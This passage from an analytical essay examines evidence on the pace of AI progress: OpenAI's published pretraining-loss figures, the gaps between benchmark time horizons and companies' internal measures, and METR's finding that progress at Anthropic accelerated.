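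*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, argues that the acceleration of 2024 happened at one company, OpenAI. Its models' rate of improvement on the ECI about doubled, and they took over the frontier. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, which was slightly faster than OpenAI's earlier pace. If this is right, the industry's record might have kept rising at its earlier rate in 2024 even without OpenAI's reasoning models. However, Anthropic is not a clean comparison, since it was also using reinforcement learning.

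### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI published a direct measure of its pretraining: log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from the company's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it improved more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

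In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models. So OpenAI's pretraining stalled around GPT-4 in 2023, about a year and a half before reasoning models arrived.

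This fits Ge and colleagues' idea that reasoning was driving growth, but not their idea that base ability had levelled off. A method that has reached its limit should not start improving again, but OpenAI's pretraining did with GPT-5.3.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account the flat stretch was one company's engineering failure, and the steep fall since then is partly catching up. The current rate would then be a poor guide to 2027, and the move to reasoning would not be a case of one paradigm replacing another that had run out.

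The curve itself may also be misleading. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits the sample of text is small. The break date is also estimated from the data, and only a few of the 13 models can come after it.

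The trend in the broader capability measures did not change at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR proposed a possible reason in December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. Whatever the cause, a sevenfold change in loss with no matching break in the ECI is a good reason not to use loss to test the thesis.

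### Work that a program cannot mark

The claim passed the test on software tasks with automatic marking, but results elsewhere are weaker. METR's November update included open-ended work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even on code, automatic marking can overstate a model's ability. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

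Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level at the top of the ECI. Models with similar ECI scores can therefore differ greatly in practical usefulness.

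Naam goes further and argues that the exponential charts are wrong about both the level and the growth of AI's abilities. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. Extrapolating from the ECI, he gets a frontier time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate and 177 times Google's, so those estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

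The larger ratios overstate the problem because they compare the best model from any company with the models that OpenAI and Google had. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He answers three objections in an addendum: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the difference in level. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, it must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With METR's curve and β at 1, its 80% horizon then drops from an hour to 15 minutes. On these assumptions, this fourfold drop is too small to account for a factor of 33.

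A constant share of impossible tasks also wouldn't explain slower growth, because it would shorten every model's horizon by the same factor. Messier requests could explain it. If employees hand over messier work as models improve, success at a given task length will rise more slowly than ability. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, which is their main advantage over company data.

METR's research partly supports Naam. METR found that AI performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. But it also found similar exponential trends in several other domains, at very different levels. Four months of data from one company are not enough to refute those trends, since a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would double only about once in that time.

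Naam's figures can't decide the test that started in March 2025, because OpenAI's internal series has no baseline from before mid-2026. But they do limit what we can conclude from the pass, because a model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks may be reliable on only a few minutes of ordinary company work. Nobody has yet shown that the horizon on company work is growing as fast as the horizon on METR's tasks.

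### Faster progress at Anthropic

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the ECI in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 a year later. If both scores are on the same version of the index, that is a rise of 20 points in a year, compared with about 14 a year since September 2024. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from about 152 to 158, so these two scores are weak evidence that growth has sped up again.

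The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is clearer. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9-fold on the company's internal version of the index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, but Cotra describes it as the twelve months before October 2025. The same recent growth looks like a larger acceleration when progress in the baseline period was slower.

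If AI alone caused the doubling, it must have increased researchers' effective labour by much more than twofold. Cotra reasons that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before, because they are only one source of progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so if labour and compute matter about equally, that improvement would require four to nine times as much effective labour. She settles on roughly tenfold because new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

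Outsiders cannot check most of this because parts of METR's assessment are redacted. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the remaining graph and found that a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well.

OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, once, at different times. The post by nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup could be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later. This explanation would matter more for the thesis, because much of the apparent new source of growth in 2026 would then be one paradigm spreading between companies, and the next paradigm would still have to appear.
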